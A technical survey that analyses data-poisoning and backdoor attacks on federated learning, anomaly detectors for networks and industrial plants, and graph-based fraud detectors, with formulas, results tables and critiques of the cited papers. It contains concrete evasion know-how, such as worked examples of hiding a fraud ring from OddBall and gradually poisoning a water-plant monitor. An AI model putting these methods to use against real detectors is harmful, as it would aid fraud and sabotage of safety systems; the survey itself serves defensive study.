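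Sun, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning*, re-ran PoisonGAN alongside other attacks. Each malicious participant relabelled one class as another (6 as 0, for instance) and enlarged its data by 10% with generated images. With 30% of participants malicious, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 72.9% with label flipping alone and to 72.7% when generated images were added. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, it fell to 85.5% and 85.1% respectively. On CIFAR-100, flipping alone lowered accuracy slightly more than flipping with generated images.

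This is a weak test of PoisonGAN's main idea. An attack on one class out of ten barely changes overall accuracy. The participants also received their images at random, so the malicious ones already had examples of the class they wanted to mislabel and gained little by imitating other participants' examples.

### VagueGAN

Sun's group first presented its own attack, VagueGAN, in 2023. The attack lowers the quality of the images without changing their labels. Before federated training starts, each malicious participant trains a conditional GAN (one that generates images for a given label) on its own data. It replaces every genuine image with a generated one that has the same label, then follows the server's training instructions exactly, using these images.

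The images should be recognisable but noisy. To get this effect, Sun and colleagues add a suppression factor $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 to the GAN loss:

$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_x[\log((1+\kappa) D(x))] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - (1+\kappa) D(G(z)))].$$

They derive that the distribution of generated images $p_g$ then settles at

$$p_g(x) = \frac{1-\kappa}{1+\kappa}\; p_d(x),$$

where $p_d$ is the distribution of the real ones. This can't be right, because a probability distribution has to add up to 1, and with their default of $\kappa = 0.2$ the right-hand side adds up to two thirds. Writing $D' = (1+\kappa)D$ also turns the loss back into that of an ordinary GAN, whose ideal generator copies the real data exactly. In theory, then, $\kappa$ makes no difference to where training ends.

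The value of $\kappa$ does seem to matter when training stops early, as it does here. Sun and colleagues recommend training the GAN for about half the passes over the data that it needs to converge. On Fashion-MNIST, the generated images were no longer vague after 600 passes and stopped changing after 1,000. In a test with 400 passes, raising $\kappa$ from 0.1 to 0.4 increased the damage and made the updates easier to detect, presumably because $\kappa$ changes the course of training. For anyone reproducing the attack, it is probably better to tune $\kappa$ by experiment than to use the formula.

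The federation had 60 participants, and the server selected ten of them in each of 200 rounds. The table gives main-task accuracy, averaged over ten runs, when the data was divided at random. For comparison, one column gives the accuracy with participants who simply added heavy Gaussian noise to their images.

| Dataset | No attack | VagueGAN, 10% malicious | VagueGAN, 30% malicious | Heavy noise, 30% malicious |
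|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7% | 98.4% | 97.5% | 98.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.0% | 86.8% | 84.8% | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.3% | 74.0% | 71.9% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.7% | 48.3% | 39.4% | 48.6% |
| Mini-ImageNet | 49.3% | 41.2% | 29.4% | 36.2% |

The damage is severe on the two tasks with a hundred classes but small on the three with ten, where VagueGAN beats plain noise by about a point at most. Some of the damage is also temporary. Accuracy generally fell after a round in which more than two of the ten selected participants were malicious, then returned to normal after a few ordinary rounds, though recovery took longer on the harder datasets.

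The stronger argument for using a generator is that its poison is harder to detect. A common defence uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the participants' models differ most, to reduce each model to two numbers. It then removes participants whose numbers are far from the rest. In a federation with six malicious participants out of 20, this defence caught 5.1 of the six on average when they used heavy noise, but only 0.9 when they used VagueGAN.

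### Model consistency-based defence

Sun and colleagues noticed that VagueGAN's poisoned models lie in the expected region but too close together. A participant's model normally shifts from round to round, but the models from a VagueGAN participant stayed within a much smaller area, which the group attributes to the similarity of GAN outputs. Training on the same records every round can't alone explain this, since honest participants do that too. A GAN tends to produce less varied data than the real data, and training on less varied images probably moves a model in much the same direction each round.

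Their defence, model consistency-based defence (MCD), looks for this. The server stores each participant's models over a period of 80 rounds, reduced to two dimensions by PCA. For participant $i$ it computes the average position $c_i$, called the centroid, and the average distance from it, called the footprint:

$$d_i = \frac{1}{|Q_i|}\sum_{\theta \in Q_i} \lVert \theta - c_i \rVert,$$

where $Q_i$ is the set of stored models. To know what is normal, the server also trains a model itself, as a participant that is certain to be honest. It picks out the participants whose centroid and footprint are close to its own, and averages their values into a baseline $(c_{\text{base}}, d_{\text{base}})$. Everyone then gets a score,

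$$h_i = \lambda_1 \frac{\lVert c_i - c_{\text{base}} \rVert}{d_{\text{base}}} + \lambda_2\, \lvert d_{\text{base}} - d_i \rvert,$$

with $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 2$ in the experiments. If a score exceeds the median by more than a chosen factor between 1 and 3, the server ignores that participant from then on.

In one VagueGAN run with 20 participants, the baseline footprint was 5.55. The four malicious participants had footprints between 0.92 and 1.35, and the honest ones had footprints between 3.29 and 8.33. The scores printed for this run don't follow the formula. A participant with a footprint of 8.33 gets 0.43, but the formula gives about 6. The printed scores seem to count only narrow footprints, while the formula also penalises participants whose models vary unusually widely. All four malicious participants score highest either way, but an implementer would need to know which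 version produced the results.

The next table shows how many of six malicious participants each defence detected on Fashion-MNIST, averaged over ten runs. UMAP is a non-linear alternative to PCA.

| Attack | PCA | UMAP | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 5.3 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Label flipping with PoisonGAN | 5.5 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Heavy noise | 5.1 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| VagueGAN | 0.9 | 0.7 | 5.8 |

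With MCD in place, accuracy under VagueGAN was 87.9%, almost the same as without any attack. So losing the data of six participants out of 20 cost next to nothing, and the fall to 84.8% without a defence came from the poison itself. (The two figures may not be strictly comparable. The one without a defence matches the result for 60 participants, while the detection tests had 20.)

These results are strong, but they cover a narrow case. The detection tests used images divided at random, so all honest participants had similar data, whereas three companies with different customers would not. A company whose payments are all alike might train models that barely change from round to round, and the server would then exclude it permanently. MCD also requires the server to have trustworthy labelled data, and its first check comes only after the poison has been affecting the model for 80 rounds.

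Sun and colleagues state that the defence works when the attacker keeps using the same VagueGAN model but may fail if the attacker varies the settings. The attacker could retrain the generator every few rounds or mix in some genuine images. Sun and colleagues didn't test such an adaptive attack.

### Diffusion models

Part of the same group has since presented an attack meant to avoid the narrow footprint. In *PCDM*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) replace the GAN with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images step by step and can then turn pure noise into a new image. They attribute the narrow footprint to GANs' tendency to collapse, and expect diffusion to produce more variety.

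To make the images harmful, the attacker adds a random "poisoning vector" at every denoising step and controls its mean and spread. The attacker also uses far fewer steps than a standard diffusion model, which takes about 1,000 small steps to turn an image into noise. If each step replaces about a tenth of the remaining signal's variance with noise, roughly 48 are enough. This coarser process takes less computation, and the vaguer images it produces suit the attacker.

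When projected to two dimensions, PCDM's updates are spread out about as widely as honest ones. Sun and colleagues report that the attack largely evades the defences they tried, including MCD. They also write that it consistently does more damage than earlier attacks, but in their own results it sometimes does less. With randomly divided data and 30% of participants malicious, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 71.7% under PCDM and 71.9% under VagueGAN. On CIFAR-100, PCDM did more damage at a 30% share (37.3% against 39.4%) but less at 20% (44.7% against 42.4%). When the participants' data differed, VagueGAN did more damage on CIFAR-100 at both shares.

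Even these comparisons are doubtful. The VagueGAN figures in *PCDM* equal those from 2024 after rounding, although the stated number of participants rose from 60 to 100. If the group reused the old results, it tested the two attacks under different conditions, and differences of half a point mean very little.

PCDM shows that diffusion models can generate the poison, but it doesn't show that they have replaced GANs. PoiCGAN, which appeared two months earlier, in March 2026, uses a GAN.

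### PoiCGAN

VagueGAN and PCDM lower accuracy across all classes. PoiCGAN makes the global model misclassify one class, the source, as another, the target, without changing its other predictions. In the fraud example, the model would classify one type of fraud as legitimate. The attack uses no trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to alter inputs later.

The attack changes images and labels together, and does so by misinforming the discriminator of a conditional GAN. The attacker trains the discriminator to accept genuine source images with the target label $t$ as real. It also learns to accept images of all other classes with their correct labels, and to reject generated images with the label $t$. Its loss is

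$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\mathbb{E}_{x_i}[\log D(x_i \mid y_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{x_s}[\log D(x_s \mid t)] - \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z \mid t) \mid t))],$$

where $x_s$ is a source image and $x_i$ an image of any other class with its true label $y_i$. When the attacker then asks the generator for the target class, it produces something that looks like the source class, already mislabelled.

The generator's loss in the paper, $-\mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z \mid t) \mid t))]$, has the wrong sign. Minimising it would train the generator to make images that the discriminator can easily reject, which is the opposite of the aim described in the text. Liu and colleagues have published their code, so a reader can check which version they ran.

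PoiCGAN was tested on photographs of power-line defects (InsPLAD), steel surface defects (NEU-CLS) and material textures (Kylberg). When 40% of participants were malicious, the attack succeeded on an average of 84.0% of source images, 15.6 to 30.8 percentage points more than three earlier attacks. The 83.97% that the abstract gives as the improvement over those attacks is actually the success rate. Main-task accuracy averaged 85.1%, about nine points below its level without an attack, while the earlier attacks lowered it by more than 20 points.

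As in VagueGAN, the attack works best when the attacker stops training the generator early. On the textures, 200 training rounds gave a success rate of 80% with accuracy close to 90%. With many more rounds, the generated images became so similar to real source images that the attack amounted to plain label flipping, and the success rate fell. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to honest participants, who teach the model the correct label for nearly identical images. If so, blurring and relabelling real source images might work just as well without a GAN, but they didn't include that comparison.

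They also tested one defence on each dataset:

| Dataset | Defence | Attack success | Best earlier attack | Main-task accuracy (no attack, no defence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsPLAD | FLAME (clustering, clipping and added noise) | 56.5% | 13.0% | 86.2% (88.4%) |
| NEU-CLS | RLR (adjusts the learning rate) | 70.0% | 55.0% | 77.3% (94.4%) |
| Kylberg | Krum (keeps the most central update) | 75.0% | 25.0% | 87.8% (99.2%) |

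The success rates for InsPLAD seem to be based on only 23 images, since they are all multiples of 1/23. The 56.5% rate is presumably 13 images out of 23. None of the four defect classes has 23 test images, but one of the three types of equipment within the rust class does. With so small a sample, the true rate behind the 56.5% could plausibly be anywhere from about 37% to 74%. PoiCGAN's lead on this dataset is too large to be chance, but the exact figure is unreliable.

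Krum was also unlikely to stop the attack, because its guarantee requires at least 11 updates when four are malicious, and the server drew only ten participants per round. The attack isn't stealthy on steel defects, since an operator who expected 94% accuracy and got 77% would surely investigate.

Liu and colleagues measure stealth by the distance between the average poisoned model and the average honest one, after reduction to two dimensions. On InsPLAD, PoiCGAN's distance was less than a fifth of the earlier attacks'. VagueGAN passed a similar test, but MCD still detected it by its footprint. Once the attack begins, PoiCGAN's malicious participants train only on generated images of one kind, so their footprints may well be narrow too. Liu and colleagues did not test PoiCGAN against MCD.

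### False updates from a graph autoencoder

Kai Li and colleagues (2024) poison the model directly and need no training data. They build false updates with a variational graph autoencoder, a network that compresses a graph into short random codes and reconstructs it from them. This graph links the participants' updates to each other and is separate from the graphs of accounts and payments on which a GNN trains. The attack can therefore target a federation that is learning to classify ordinary images.

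The attacker collects honest participants' updates, encodes the relations between them, and reconstructs an altered version of those relations. The attacker then uses the altered relations to derive an update that resembles the honest ones closely enough to pass as one, but pulls the global model in a harmful direction. Some defences measure how far each update lies from the others, which is the property the attacker imitates.

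The attacker first has to see the honest updates, for instance by listening in on an unprotected wireless link, so Xie and colleagues' objection to attacks that depend on other participants' updates applies here too. If three companies send their updates to a server over encrypted connections, each sees only its own update and the new global model. With plain averaging and known weights, a company can subtract its own contribution to get the weighted sum of the other two updates, but it can't separate them. With only two companies, the same subtraction gives each company the other's exact update.

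## Poisoning models whose task is to detect anomalies

Retraining makes the bank's detector vulnerable to poisoning because every payment it accepts is used to train the next version as an example of normal behavior. An attacker can submit payments that fall just inside the boundary of what the detector accepts, wait for retraining to move that boundary, and repeat the process.

### How far a patient attacker can move the boundary

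A very simple detector shows what limits him. It keeps the average $c$ of $n$ past payments and accepts any new payment within a distance $r$ of it. The most effective poison lies exactly on the boundary, in the direction of the fraud he is planning. If the detector averages over everything it has ever accepted, $m$ such payments move the centre by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{r}{n+i} \approx r \ln\!\Big(1 + \frac{m}{n}\Big).$$

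With $n = 1000$, the attacker needs about 19,000 poisoned payments to move the centre by $3r$. A detector can instead give each new payment a fixed weight of $1/n$, so that old payments gradually lose influence and the centre adapts to changes in customers' behaviour. Each poisoned payment then moves the centre by $r/n$, so the attacker needs only 3,000.

Both figures assume that nobody else makes any payments. Honest payments pull the centre back, and if the attacker supplies a share $v$ of the data, a detector that forgets settles at the distance $d$ where the two pulls balance:

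$$v\,r = (1-v)\,d, \qquad d = \frac{v}{1-v}\,r.$$

An attacker who controls a tenth of the data can never move the centre further than $r/9$, however long the attack lasts. Moving it $3r$ takes three quarters of the data. But once the centre has moved far enough, the detector starts to flag honest payments and stops learning from them, so they pull the centre back less strongly. A rise in false alarms is therefore a warning sign, and the bank shouldn't respond by simply retraining.

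*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives bounds for detectors of this kind when the attacker has full or limited control over the traffic and when false alarms are capped. It similarly concludes that poisoning works well against an unconstrained detector, but that suitable constraints can make poisoning arbitrarily difficult.

### Detectors built on principal components

Internet backbone operators record the traffic volume on many routes at once, and volumes on different routes tend to rise and fall together. A detector can use PCA to find the $K$ directions in which traffic varied most during training. It treats those directions as normal and scores a new measurement $y$ by whatever they can't account for,

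$$s(y) = \lVert (I - P)(y - \mu) \rVert^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the average traffic and $P$ projects onto the normal directions. A denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic, adds a volume $a$ along one route. Taken alone, that adds $a^2 \sin^2\varphi$ to the score, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the route and the normal directions. At 90 degrees the whole attack counts. At 30 degrees only a quarter of it does.

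The attacker therefore tries to reduce the angle before attacking. In *Evading Anomaly Detection* (2008), he controls one entry point to the network and spends the preceding week sending chaff, useless traffic of widely varying volume, along the route he plans to flood. PCA treats the directions of greatest variance as normal, so the chaff turns those directions towards that route. A single compromised entry point could raise the chance of evading detection sixfold.

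Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, tested three poisoning schemes against this detector and found that attackers could substantially improve their chances of evading it. *Antidote* also introduced a defence that replaces PCA with a method less sensitive to extreme values. This defence resisted the poisoning and raised far fewer false alarms than the poisoned original, presumably because chaff relies on extreme values. It should help much less against an attacker who shifts the data in small steps.

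### Two studies of one water plant

In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai investigate whether an autoencoder that monitors an industrial plant would miss gradual changes, like the frog in the fable that stays in the pot because the water warms slowly. Their attacker has compromised one sensor and plans to report a false water level, so that the plant's controller lets a tank overflow or run dry. The detector receives the same false readings as the controller.

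Their paper and the later one with Biggio pose essentially the same problem, which the later one writes as

$$\min_{D_p} L(Y^a, w^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_w \mathcal{L}(D_{tr} \cup D_p, w), \quad g(D_p, w^*) \le \tau, \quad g(D_{val}, w^*) \le \tau.$$

The attacker chooses poison $D_p$ so that a detector trained on it and the genuine data $D_{tr}$ has a small error $L$ on the planned attack $Y^a$. The function $g$ is the detector's alert score and $\tau$ its threshold. Neither the poison nor clean validation data $D_{val}$ may set off an alert.

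Interpolation is the simpler of the two methods. The attacker starts from harmless readings $y_p$ and tries

$$y_c = y_p + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\,(y_a - y_p),$$

which is halfway to the attack when $\rho = 1$. If $y_c$ raises an alert, he shortens the step. Otherwise he lets the detector train on $y_c$ and takes the next step from there.

The back-gradient method calculates how a small change in the poison would alter the trained detector's error on the attack. The change can affect every step of training, so the method undoes the training updates one at a time, from last to first, and adds up the effects. It requires detailed knowledge of how the detector learns.

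The first paper reports resilience and the second reports success, but they tested rather different things.

| | Kravchik and Shabtai, February 2020 | Kravchik and colleagues, December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Ten from the SWaT recordings, at their recorded size and then clipped | Seven of the same ten, simulated on attack-free data |
| Size of the false readings | Up to 1.814 on a level sensor that normally reads 0 to 1 | A change of at most 1.0 on sensors that normally read −0.5 to 0.5 |
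| Signals the detector models | Two, then four in follow-up tests | Three or four |
| Length of the modelled sequences | 2 time steps | 2 to 30 time steps |
| Alert threshold | 0.2, with 0.1 in one follow-up test | 0.2, with 0.1 for three attacks |
| Outcome | None succeeded at recorded size, four did after clipping, and all four failed in follow-up tests | Interpolation succeeded in 25 of 28 tests, back-gradient in 20 of 28 |

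The size of the false readings probably explains most of the disagreement. In the recordings, the attackers often reported values far beyond anything in the training data. The second paper couldn't use those recordings directly, because they contain the false readings but not the true ones. It applied similar manipulations to clean data instead, which produced less extreme values.

The second detector could not have learned to accept some of the recorded attacks, because its last layer can't output anything above 1. The reading of 1.814 becomes 1.314 on the second paper's scale, so the error is at least 0.314, above the threshold of 0.2. The success on the simulated version of this attack therefore doesn't contradict the earlier failure on the recorded one.

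The four successes in the first paper were weak. One needed no poison, because the clipped attack was already below the threshold, and it failed when the threshold dropped to 0.1. The other three failed once the detector modelled two more signals. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that modelling more signals makes a detector robust, but the second paper's results are harder to reconcile with this. For two of these three attacks, its detector modelled the same four signals (a tank's level, its inflow, a valve and a pump), yet poisoning succeeded with only one or two samples when the sequences were short.

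The two papers define an attack's magnitude differently, which may be part of the explanation. The first defines it as the distance outside the normal range, though it lists 1.814 for the attack above, which is the reading itself and not its distance from 1. The second defines it as the difference between the true reading and the false one. If the first paper's definition applies to the clipped attacks, they lay at least 0.25 outside the range, while a change of 1.0 in the second paper can run from the bottom of the range to the top without leaving it.

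Both papers' experiments on artificial waves support this interpretation. Attacks at the top of the wave, where a false reading leaves the normal range, were harder to hide than attacks at the bottom. With sequences of 12 time steps, back-gradient poisoning in the second paper could hide a change of 0.9 at the bottom but only 0.4 at the top. This suggests that an attacker could more easily poison the bank's detector to accept an ordinary amount in an unusual context than a payment larger than any previous one.

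### How many samples the attacker needs

The second paper reports how many poisoning samples interpolation required. Each sample is a stretch of readings long enough to contain the signal's natural rhythm. A dash means that the method found no solution within 300 attempts. The last three columns show results for the stricter threshold of 0.1.

| Time steps per sequence | Attack 7 | Attack 32 | Attack 33 | Attack 36 | Attack 3 | Attack 16 | Attack 31 |
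|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | – | 31 |
| 20 | 6 | 5 | 11 | 35 | 4 | – | 29 |
| 30 | 15 | 5 | 19 | 32 | 8 | – | 39 |

Four of the seven attacks needed only a single sample against the detector with the shortest sequences, so the poisoning was not gradual in these cases. The detector accepted a sample at most halfway to the attack, which is the limit for a first step, and accepted the full attack after one retraining.

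Longer sequences help because each reading appears in many overlapping sequences, and a false reading has to be plausible in all of them. On SWaT as a whole, lengthening the sequences from 1 time step to 40 lowered the detector's F1 score only from 0.846 to 0.824.

The detection threshold matters at least as much. Kravchik and colleagues found that it could be lowered to 0.05 on SWaT without causing false alarms, so the standard setting of 0.2 gave the attacker four times as much room as necessary. For attack 7, each detector had a threshold below which poisoning stopped working.

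They also ran two detectors together, one using sequences of 2 time steps and the other using 22, and either could raise the alarm. On the artificial waves, hiding a change of 0.5 took 8 samples against the first detector alone, 5 against the second alone and 62 against both. This tested one method on synthetic data, but the two-detector setup is easy to copy.

Both papers suggest that time limits the attacker. In the first, poisoning an artificial signal took more poison than there was training data once the change reached 0.4. In the second, an attacker with unlimited time could hide nearly any change that the detector's output layer allowed. But a real plant drifts during a long attack, which can make old poison useless, and the operator has longer to notice that something is wrong with a sensor.

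### When the attacker knows less, and when the plant reacts

The work described so far assumes an attacker who knows the detector completely. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) extends the second paper and relaxes this assumption for artificial signals.

The poison often still worked when the detector trained with a different optimiser from the one the attacker had assumed. The paper reports success rates of 40% for Momentum and 28% for Adam, but its results table gives higher ones. The original poison succeeded in 16 of the 30 settings listed, and it also worked with Momentum in 13 of those 16 (81%) and with Adam in nine (56%). The reported rates seem to come from dividing by 32, which counts each original success twice.

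When the attacker guessed the detector's sequence length wrong, poison made for shorter sequences usually still worked, but poison made for longer ones usually failed. Poison made for an autoencoder did not fool a convolutional network in any of 70 settings. It reduced that network's error on the attack by a comparable amount, but not enough to avoid the alarm. An operator who wants a second detector would probably benefit from choosing one with a different architecture as well as a different sequence length.

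The 2022 paper also moved from recordings to a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, in which controllers respond to sensor readings. In one attack, a sensor overstates the flow out of a separator for almost three hours. A controller closes the valve to compensate, and liquid builds up behind it. When the false readings stop, the valve opens, the next vessel floods and the plant shuts down automatically. The cause is hard to find because the shutdown happens away from the compromised sensor and after the tampering has ended.

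Poisoning the detector of such a plant is harder because the poison also changes how the plant behaves. It disturbs the other sensors' readings, which the detector may notice, and it can trigger the shutdown too early. The attacker therefore needed two more models, one to predict the other readings' response and one to predict whether the plant would shut down. The attacker added poison only when the predicted chance of a shutdown was below a limit, usually 40%, and launched the attack only when it was above 80%. The back-gradient method was too erratic for this, so the team used only interpolation.

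| Attack | Alerts without poisoning | Alerts after poisoning | Poisoning samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed of one ingredient overstated | 276 | 0 | 11 |
| Separator outflow overstated | 349 | 71 | 5 |
| Separator outflow understated | 73 | 0 | 4 |
| Separator outflow stuck at one value | 133 | 0 | 4 |

The 71 remaining alerts came immediately before the shutdown, too late to be useful. So poisoning succeeded in all four cases, against a detector that used sequences of 20 time steps. But the team had designed the attacks by running the simulator many times, and for one attack it collected more than 19,000 cases to train the shutdown predictor. An attacker can't rehearse this way on a real plant without being noticed, although a state-sponsored group might build its own simulator.

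### Attack records in the training data

Attacks can also poison a detector without being designed to. If an intruder is already active while the operator collects training data, the intruder's traffic becomes part of what the detector learns as normal. In *Robustness of Deep Autoencoder in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination* (2018), Madani and Vlajic studied an attacker who gradually adds existing malicious records to the training data, without designing new ones.

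*Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) compared six detectors on three collections of network traffic, with 20 runs per setting. The table below shows F1 scores on the most modern collection, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with a column for each ratio of attack data in training.

| Detector | 0% | 5% | 8% | 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUAD (autoencoder that re-selects its training data) | 67.5 | 56.5 | 51.3 | 43.7 |
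| Plain deep autoencoder | 63.0 | 53.1 | 45.3 | 42.0 |
| NeuTraLAD (learned transformations of the data) | 61.7 | 49.1 | 30.0 | 24.8 |
| ALAD (GAN-based) | 49.5 | 39.8 | 35.7 | 35.0 |
| DAGMM (autoencoder with a density model) | 41.7 | 30.4 | 25.7 | 15.9 |
| DSEBM (energy-based model) | 32.9 | 32.5 | 32.3 | 31.8 |

DSEBM's score hardly changes, but it was already low. DUAD has the best score in every column. It clusters its training data at intervals and drops the clusters that vary most, on the assumption that they contain the anomalies. On NSL-KDD, an older dataset, its score falls only from 91.7 to 91.5 with 12% contamination. On the newer traffic it loses over a third of its score, probably because many of those attacks look like ordinary traffic and end up in the clusters it keeps. An attacker designing poisoned data would also try to make it look like ordinary traffic.

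The most worrying result came from a much smaller amount of poison. When attack records from a botnet made up 1% of the training data, the plain autoencoder no longer detected that botnet at all, and its overall F1 fell from 63% to 53%. With so little poison, an intruder gains far more by concentrating it on one kind of attack than by spreading it over many.

These scores are inflated in one respect, because the researchers used labelled attacks from the test data to choose the threshold that gave each detector the best F1. A bank that sets its threshold from the training data alone would set it on poisoned data. On the other hand, if one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, overlooked fraud alone can't make up 1% of the training data, so someone would have to add the rest deliberately. In network traffic, a single flooding attack can produce that many records in an afternoon.

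### Federated intrusion detection

Federated learning gives the attacker more places from which to poison the detector. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2020) considered home networks where a security gateway monitors the traffic of cameras, plugs and other connected devices. Each gateway trains a local detector and sends it to a server, which combines the local detectors into one that all the gateways share.

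The attacker controls none of the gateways, but compromises a few of the devices behind them. While the gateways are training, these devices add small amounts of malicious traffic to their normal traffic. The gateways follow the training procedure correctly, but the updates they send contain a backdoor, so the joint detector learns to classify the attacker's traffic as benign. In experiments with traffic from 46 devices, the attacker could implant the backdoor gradually and evade the defences against poisoned updates that the researchers tested.

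Contracts that keep participants honest don't protect against this attack, because every participant is already honest. For the bank, the equivalent would be a fraudster who opens accounts with all three companies and shapes the data each one trains on.

The protection that averaging gives the other participants depends on the attacker's share, as in the simple detector above. Suppose three equally weighted companies each send the average of the payments they accepted, and one is dishonest but reports only payments that the shared detector would accept. Its share is $v = 1/3$, so it can keep the detector's centre up to half a radius from the true position. If it can send any number, there is no such limit.

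An attacker can also shift the detection threshold instead of changing the score of his own activity. *Poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment*, a blog post by the security company F-Secure, describes a shared model of which programs launch which others on a computer. Rare pairs are considered suspicious, and the thresholds for the different levels of suspicion depend on the distribution of scores across all pairs. A malicious participant reports many rare pairs unrelated to the planned attack. These pairs fill the low end of the distribution, which lowers the thresholds.

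In a hypothetical example, a model contains 1,000 pairs and flags the rarest 1%, or ten pairs. If an attacker adds 200 even rarer pairs, the model flags twelve, all of them decoys. The pair the attacker intends to use passes, even though it has not become more common. A server that only checks for inflated counts of particular pairs would miss this. It could instead check how many new rare pairs each participant contributes, but a company with unusual software would legitimately contribute many. F-Secure also mentions a cruder method that relies on negative values, which the server can stop by discarding any local model that contains one.

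Attacks in this literature use GANs for both poisoning and evasion. PoisonGAN uses one during training to make records that change the model. A 2017 attack by Feng and colleagues, which Kravchik and Shabtai describe, uses one to learn how an unknown industrial detector behaves and to generate sensor readings that the detector will miss. This is evasion because the detector doesn't change, so a high success rate is not evidence that poisoning works.

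However, retraining can turn evasion into poisoning, because a detector that learns from everything it didn't flag will learn from the readings that evaded it. A generator built only for evasion could therefore also poison the detector, and each retraining might make the next evasion easier. The Kravchik papers would be a natural place to test this, but they produce their poison with interpolation and back-gradients, not a generator.

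### OddBall and BinarizedAttack

A detector that works on a graph judges an account by its connections, so an attacker can poison it by changing who deals with whom. OddBall, which Akoglu, McGlohon and Faloutsos introduced in 2010, is one of the simplest and makes the mechanism easy to see. For each account $i$ it counts the counterparties $N_i$ and the edges $E_i$ in the neighbourhood, meaning the account's own edges plus those between its counterparties. In many real graphs the two follow a power law, so OddBall fits a straight line to their logarithms:

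$$\log E_i \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log N_i.$$

If none of the counterparties deal with each other, the neighbourhood is a star and $E_i = N_i$. If all of them do, it is a clique and $E_i = N_i(N_i+1)/2$. Most accounts fall in between, and those far from the line are suspicious. With $\hat{E}_i = e^{\beta_0} N_i^{\beta_1}$ for the number of edges the line predicts, the score is

$$S_i = \frac{\max(E_i, \hat{E}_i)}{\min(E_i, \hat{E}_i)} \, \ln\big(|E_i - \hat{E}_i| + 1\big).$$

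In an invented fraud ring, an account has 16 counterparties who all pay each other, so $E = 136$. If the line is $\hat{E} = N^{1.5}$, it predicts 64 edges and the account scores 9.1. The ring could remove 40 of the connections between its members, which would lower the score to 5.2. The score would fall much further if the account made small payments to 12 strangers. Each stranger adds one to $N$ and one to $E$, so the account would have $N = 28$ and $E = 148$, which is almost exactly on the line, and would score about 0.15. Adding payments is also easier than removing them, since nobody can delete a payment from the bank's records.

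Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *BinarizedAttack*, automate the search for such changes. The attacker has a set $T$ of accounts to hide and may change at most $B$ edges of the original graph $A_0$:

$$\min_A \sum_{i \in T} S_i\big(A, \beta^*(A)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - A_0 \rVert_1 \le B.$$

The table $A$ has a 1 for each pair of connected accounts and a 0 for every other pair. The attack counts as poisoning because OddBall fits its line to the same graph that it then checks for anomalies, so every change to the edges also changes $\beta^*$. Unlike an autoencoder's weights, $\beta^*$ has an exact formula, so the attacker doesn't have to simulate training.

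The problem is hard because an edge either exists or doesn't. A graph of 1,000 accounts has 499,500 possible edges, far too many to try all combinations. Gradient methods need quantities that change smoothly, but an attacker who treats edges as fractions may find a solution that no longer works when rounded. BinarizedAttack keeps a continuous number for each possible change but rounds it to yes or no before calculating the score, so the score always refers to a graph that could exist. It then uses the gradient of that score to adjust the continuous number. In the team's experiments, this hid the target accounts with a limited number of changes, and the altered graphs also misled detectors based on learned embeddings.

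In a large graph, a few changed edges would hardly move the line. The account in the example escapes detection because its own neighbourhood has changed, and it would have escaped even if the bank had fitted the line the month before. Robust regression, which limits the influence of outlying points on the line, would therefore do little to stop the attack. The bank might do better to ignore very small payments, or to count only counterparties with whom an account deals repeatedly.

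### Fraud gangs against graph neural networks

GNN fraud detectors learn from labelled cases and use the accounts' features as well as their connections. A gang can attack them by opening new accounts. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, AAAI 2025) introduces MonTi, an attack that hides a whole group of fraudsters at once. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, generates the features and connections of all the new accounts together. It can give some accounts more connections than others, whereas earlier methods gave each the same number. MonTi outperformed earlier account-injection methods on five graphs that cover spam reviews, fake news and medical insurance fraud.

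Kipf and Welling's rule for a GNN layer shows why a new account can have so much influence. Suppose a fraudulent account has two counterparties and the gang connects it to a new account that has no other connections. The new account's features then enter the sum with a weight of $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 2} \approx 0.35$, while the fraudulent account's own features have a weight of only $1/4$, so one new account with a clean record can count for more than the fraudster's own behaviour.

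The attack is evasion if the bank trained its model before the new accounts appeared. It becomes poisoning if the bank later retrains on the larger graph and labels the hidden fraudsters as genuine because nobody caught them. The bank could weaken the attack by giving less weight to recently opened accounts. But real fraud rings also use such accounts, so the detector would lose some of the connections that reveal them.

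## Attacks by a participant in vertical federated graph learning

A gang that wants to hide a fraudster in the bank's graph has to open accounts or make payments that the bank can see. A participant in a vertical federation, such as the shop, can hide one more easily by inventing connections in its own part of the graph, which the bank never sees.

The effect of one added connection depends on how many the account already has. Suppose a GNN averages an account's own value with those of its neighbours. If three values have a mean of 0.2 and the shop adds a neighbour with a value of 1.0, the mean rises to 0.4. If fourteen values have the same starting mean, it rises only to about 0.25. An account with no neighbours is the easiest target, because the invented neighbour then supplies half of the mean.

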